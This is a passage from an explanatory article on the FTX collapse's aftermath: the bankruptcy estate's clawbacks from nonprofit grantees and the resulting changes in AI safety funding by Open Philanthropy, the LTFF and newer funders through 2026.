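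Habryka thought bankruptcy law was too harsh on nonprofits and wanted the 1998 protection extended to gifts from companies. A commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the protection does not cover deliberate fraud by the donor. The commenter added that Lightcone had at least got some useful work out of the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing.

Lightcone Infrastructure eventually settled for $1.7 million, according to its late 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. This was nearly two and a half times its original offer and a little over 40% of its FTX grants. Legal fees came to about $600,000, another 15% of the grants.

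Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would give Lightcone only half of what the fund's advisers recommended until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million, so Lightcone was still paying for the settlement after the case ended.

### Other recoveries

Kovite, citing the examiner's findings, reported that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits by May 2024 without going to court. Effective Ventures' payment would account for nearly two-fifths of that. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk, said in its account of its settlement that it had returned all its FTX money.

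The estate also contacted organisations with no connection to effective altruism. CarbonPlan, a climate research nonprofit, had received $200,000 from FTX's charity in 2021 without asking for it. In *We're returning our unsolicited donation from FTX*, Freeman (2024) wrote that the estate's lawyers emailed CarbonPlan in late December 2023 and that it agreed to return the money. CarbonPlan had already spent much of the donation on research into carbon offsets sold through blockchains, but could afford to repay it.

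### The November 2024 deadline

Under the U.S. Code, a bankruptcy estate normally has two years from the start of the case to file clawback suits. For FTX, this period ended in November 2024. The estate could have sought more time but apparently did not. Neither a demand letter nor negotiations extend the deadline, so someone who had received a letter but had not been sued by then was probably safe.

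This did not apply to grantees whom the estate had already sued, or to those who had signed a tolling agreement, which extends the deadline while the two sides negotiate. Foreign law might also give the estate more time. One grantee did not expect to feel completely safe until New Zealand's six-year limit had passed, but doubted that the estate would hire lawyers there over a modest grant.

The estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days that month, many of them against crypto businesses and political groups. White described five against recipients of its charitable and related funding:

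| Recipient | What it does | Amount FTX had paid |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Pandemic prevention | $1.2 million |
| On Ten Productions | Documentary on the origins of Covid-19 | $750,000 |
| Goodly Institute | AI tools for decision-making | $680,000 |
| Nonlinear | Support for AI safety projects | About $570,000 |
| Manifold Markets | Prediction markets, including some for charity | $508,000 |

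Two years earlier, Nonlinear had been the first to offer emergency money to other grantees. Little is public about how these five cases ended. Each involved more than $500,000, which fits the lawyers' expectation that the estate would not sue over small grants.

For people the estate had not sued, the remaining question was whether it was right to keep the money. The blogger behind Aceso Under Glass had received two grants totalling $33,000 in summer 2022 and still had about $6,000 when FTX collapsed. She ignored one email that claimed to come from the estate because it looked like a scam, and heard nothing more. Several months after the deadline, she decided she could not justify keeping the money.

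She argued that a prosperous economy depends on people not stealing, even for very good reasons. Taking the proceeds away from a thief is usually enough to remove the incentive, but FTX's executives had stolen partly to fund causes they cared about, so spending the leftover money on those causes would still give them what they wanted. She did not think the estate's plan to repay customers about 120% of their claims settled the matter, because it valued their cryptocurrency at prices from the time of the bankruptcy, and bitcoin had since risen about sixfold.

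The estate had an email address for voluntary repayments, but one grantee wrote to it for months without an answer. She then planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, unless the estate replied within a month. She chose Feeding America because FTX had shown little interest in American poverty. Another grantee had waited for the deadline and then donated their entire grant to global poverty charities.

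She counted salaries and taxes as already spent, along with the costs of an acquaintance who had quit her job and moved abroad because of an FTX grant. She was a freelancer with savings and could easily drop her own project, but she did not think that people who would suffer serious hardship should ruin their lives to return what they had left.

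## How did the loss change AI safety funding in 2022 and 2023?

The collapse also affected projects that had never taken money from FTX, because Future Fund grantees who needed new support applied to the remaining funders and competed with existing applicants. Open Philanthropy's response mattered most because it was by far the largest of those funders.

### Why Open Philanthropy raised its bar

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, responded to the loss on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and lost nothing directly. But it now had many more projects to choose from and no extra money, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them and might give less to some of those it did fund.

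Suppose a funder can afford ten projects of equal cost, and another funder closes, leaving ten more projects without support. If four of the additional projects are better than the weakest four of the original ten, the weakest four lose their funding even though their work has not become worse.

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments until Karnofsky knew how far its bar for funding would rise. At the time, it used "longtermist" for grants on AI risk, biosecurity and the related part of the effective altruism community. Staff could still approve urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear the new bar, especially small ones. They also honoured existing commitments and paid for work where a funding gap would badly disrupt a core grantee. Calls for applications stayed open, but staff put off evaluating most of the applications they received.

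Karnofsky hoped to have more clarity within about a month. The pause ended around the turn of the year, but he did not announce this until 30 January 2023, so anyone relying on public posts would have thought it lasted nearly twelve weeks.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly every longtermist grant the organization had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-associated funders. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists. One grant ranked above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant into parts, because a project's first $1 million might do much more good than its second.

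They then divided the list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They compared those costs with what they could afford each year and decided, with "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund a tier 5 grant only under certain conditions. For example, it should not take too long to investigate, and staff had to accept that Open Philanthropy might later stop funding that tier.

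For every $100 million of Open Philanthropy's own past longtermist grants, the result was roughly this:

| Tier | Past grants | Under the new bar |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or better | $40M | Fund |
| 5 | $30M | Fund under some conditions |
| Below 5 | $30M | Do not fund |

Karnofsky's estimate that 55% of past funding would have met the new bar assumes that about half of tier 5 would have gone ahead.

The percentages describe grants that Open Philanthropy had already approved once, and they measure dollars, so large grants affect them most. An applicant therefore could not read 55% as their chance of success. A commenter found 142 longtermist grants from the period, worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up more than half of that amount. One grant of $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology was a sixth of the total, so its position in the ranking could have changed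 the percentages more than the positions of dozens of grants to individuals. Another commenter asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, but Karnofsky did not provide them.

He would have preferred to estimate how much good each grant did per dollar and compare that with future opportunities, but he had seen several attempts at this and did not trust the results enough to act on them. When a reader asked how many times better a grant now had to be, he had no good answer.

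### How much to spend each year

The cut-off also depended on how long Open Philanthropy wanted its money to last. If a fund earns a real return of *r* a year and wants to spend the same amount each year for *n* years, it can spend this share of its starting capital annually:

*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

A fund that started with $1 billion and earned a 5% return could spend about $80 million a year (8%) for 20 years, or about $55 million a year (5.5%) for 50. If it spent a little under 5% a year, it would never run out. Karnofsky thought the difference in annual spending was fairly small, so he did not need to choose between 20 and 50 years.

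He also guessed that 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's capital would go to longtermist work, which had received about 30% of all funding up to the end of 2022. He thought longtermist spending under the new bar could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate. This implies that spending started at around 4% of the available capital, which was low enough for the capital to keep growing.

Some readers thought this was much too slow for AI safety. One asked why the AI money shouldn't be spent over five or ten years if transformative AI might arrive within 20. The same formula would allow spending about 13% a year under a ten-year plan and about 23% under a five-year plan. Karnofsky replied that extra money might be especially useful shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait was a reason to keep some back. He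 would have considered spending faster if the projects below the bar had been strong enough, but after looking through the ranking, he did not think they were.

Open Philanthropy therefore raised its funding bar partly to save money for later years. It could have funded more of tier 5 in 2023 by saving less.

### Whether to publish the tiers

A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list. GiveWell is open about which global health charities meet its bar, and the commenter thought founders of longtermist projects needed similar information to judge their chances. The list could also help other funders find good projects that Open Philanthropy had ranked too low.

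Another reader worried that people would treat the list as a ranking of organisations, although Open Philanthropy had ranked individual grants, probably using non-public information. A third pointed out that staff had compiled the list quickly to find a cut-off and had little reason to separate tier 1 from tier 2 carefully, so a published tier might easily be wrong by one. Getting consent would also take time, since there were perhaps 100 to 120 grantees and many would want to dispute their ranking first.

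Leaders of Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and a few other organisations volunteered to have their tiers made public. Jonas Vollmer volunteered the Atlas Fellowship too, but withdrew the offer because he expected readers to misinterpret the tiers.

Several people suggested privately telling each grantee its tier. This would have avoided most of the objections and warned organisations likely to lose their next grant. Karnofsky expected to end funding for more projects than usual, though he said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give them time to plan. He answered other questions under the post in March 2023 but did not respond to the requests about tiers.

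### How much of the change was due to FTX?

FTX's collapse was only one reason for the higher bar. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because the share price of Meta, which Dustin Moskovitz co-founded, fell. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that it had since regained about half of the loss. It also estimated that the supply of projects above its bar in its catastrophic risks (formerly longtermist) work had been growing by around 50% a year.

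Open Philanthropy also roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness it required of global health grants, even though the FTX Foundation had concentrated on long-term causes. Berger wrote that it changed its plans midway through 2022, months before FTX failed, because the stock market had fallen. Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have raised its standard for longtermist grants somewhat even without the collapse. It might have raised that standard less than the one for global health, since a shortage of good projects had historically limited longtermist spending more than a shortage of money.

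Some of the rise in the funding bar in late 2022 reversed an earlier fall that FTX had helped cause. Open Philanthropy agreed to help buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's huge commitments made money seem plentiful. The same grant would not have met the bar after the collapse, and Open Philanthropy later asked Effective Ventures to sell the building.

Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to be flat or higher in the coming years despite the stricter standard, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. In 2023 it was roughly flat. Open Philanthropy reported that its grantmaking on catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet". Its total giving rose from more than $650 million in 2022 to more than $750 million in 2023, but that includes global health and farm animal welfare, so the increase is poor evidence that AI safety funding grew.

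The Future Fund had awarded about $160 million in roughly six months, so even with Open Philanthropy's spending flat, the field had much less money than it had expected. Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar does not fully explain the flat spending. If the supply of projects above the bar was growing by half each year, and Open Philanthropy meant to fund all of them, its spending should have risen quickly.

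### Too few people to give the money away

This was largely because Open Philanthropy did not have enough staff to assess the grants. It later concluded that it had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks, and said its 2023 expansion was more about staffing than funding.

The staff shortage was worst in technical AI safety. Ajeya Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for this work in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount by October 2023. She thought the figure could "readily double or more" if she had more people. Her first colleague had joined the week before, while the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each. She had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety.

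The emergency grants contributed to the delay, because Cotra began hiring only after her work on them eased in January. Helping Future Fund grantees may therefore have slowed funding for everyone else in the field. However, her team had been unstable before FTX failed, since all three people who had run the programme left in 2021.

When staff are scarce, grantmakers usually cut back on small grants first, because a $10,000 grant to a stranger may take almost as long to check as a $1 million grant to a well-known organisation. According to a commenter on Wentworth's *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023), Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. Open Philanthropy's condition for tier 5 grants similarly favoured those that took little time to investigate. The Future Fund's regrantors had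 been useful to individuals partly because they spread the work of checking grants among more than 100 people.

Hiring more grantmakers was difficult. The *EA Funds organisational update* of summer 2023 attributed this to there being few opportunities to gain experience, too few senior people to manage new staff, and other valuable jobs open to good candidates. It also suggested that some people feared an association with effective altruism would limit their careers.

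*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. A commenter disagreed, saying they could immediately name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. The objection is fair when a funder already knows and trusts the organisation, but it does not apply to an unknown researcher asking for a year's salary.

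### The smaller funders run short

Small grantmakers were short of money. In July 2023, Wentworth wrote that AI alignment grantmakers had for years complained of too few good projects, but had begun to run out of money in the previous month or two. His evidence was mostly word of mouth. One commenter thought the shortage had begun with the FTX collapse, and suggested that the Future Fund's money and promises had drawn many new people into the field, who then applied to the remaining funders all at once.

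The LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, both part of EA Funds, published figures. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had provided 40% of the LTFF's funding and 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's. In summer 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with a temporary offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, appealed for donations on 29 August. The monthly figures, including matching money, were:

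| | LTFF | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Target for grants | $1M | $800,000 |
| Expected income before the appeal | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Gap before the appeal | $640,000 | $600,000 |
| Income for six months from money raised by 13 September | $550,000 | $250,000 |
| Remaining gap | $450,000 | $550,000 |

The managers based the gaps on how much they thought they could spend well, so the gaps did not mean that either fund was about to close. But the shortage was affecting good applicants. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager at the LTFF, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects he had reviewed, but expected the fund to afford far fewer. Oliver Habryka, another manager, said a lack of money was delaying several solid grants. Many were for people who had just finished SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and wanted to continue their projects.

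One donor asked why the LTFF did not pay half of each grant immediately and the rest when larger donations arrived. Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager, thought delaying payments would cause many problems. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, applicants also had good reason to be wary of money promised for later.

Linch and calebp attributed the fall in donations largely to FTX and the funding gaps it had left at other organisations, but also to losses in technology shares and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy's support for EA Funds changed because, after the Future Fund closed, both organisations wanted EA Funds to be more independent, so that small projects would rely less on one funder and feel freer to disagree with it. The two fund chairs, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, agreed to step down.

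A commenter suspected that the matching offer was a final grant to funds that no longer met Open Philanthropy's bar. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had written that the offer was not necessarily a strong endorsement. She also said the money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants, so matching did little to increase the total available to the field. The LTFF had used its full $3.5 million match by 21 December 2023, which means other donors had given at least $1.75 million.

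### More from Tallinn, and some new grantmakers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) increased its giving from roughly $18 million in 2022 to about $42 million in 2023. Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, funded its first 2023 round. The second round came to $21.29 million, but SFF's announcement included $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants had organised. Without Lightspeed, SFF's 2023 total was about $33 million, around four-fifths more than in 2022.

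Lightspeed, a new programme run by Lightcone Infrastructure and funded mainly by Tallinn, received around 600 applications. Wentworth had heard that far more of them looked promising than the programme could afford to fund. Manifund, also new, let regrantors make their own decisions, as the Future Fund had, but made its grants public. It committed about $2 million in 2023, whereas the Future Fund's regrantors had awarded $31 million in under four months.

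These programmes gave applicants more people to ask, which helped when Open Philanthropy was slow to reply. They added less new money than one might expect from the number of programmes, because Tallinn funded both SFF and Lightspeed. Adding up the funders' totals for 2023 would also count some money twice, including Lightspeed's grants and Open Philanthropy's payments to the LTFF.

### Changes since 2023

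Small funders' finances remained uneven. The EA Infrastructure Fund was not short of money in November 2024 but had become more constrained by May 2025, according to *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024). *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants for 2024 and describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money as "ridiculously contested". The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round.

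The field still depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 survey based partly on best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, over 70% of the total for the funders listed. The bulletin forecast that Coefficient Giving would give about $1 billion in 2026, but that its share would fall to around 55% because other funders were growing faster. It also forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had given nothing to AI safety in 2025.

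If those forecasts prove right, losing one funder would do less damage than it would have in 2023. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and grantmakers expect much of the other new money to come from AI company employees. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore leave several donors with less to give at the same time.

The LTFF closed in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, announced the decision on 11 August in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He and the other managers wanted to do other work, more funders were now making similar grants, and some of the projects he most wanted to support were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. He did not cite a lack of money as a reason. The managers chose not to pass on the LTFF name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected their own judgement.

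EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund to replace the LTFF. The LTFF's managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new Lightcone programme with several donors. The rest, about $1 million, would go to the new fund as a seed grant. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a full-time team that will make early-stage grants, typically below $150,000, and accept applications at any time. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* confirms the LTFF's closure and schedules an evaluation of the new fund for early 2027, when the fund should have made enough grants to judge.
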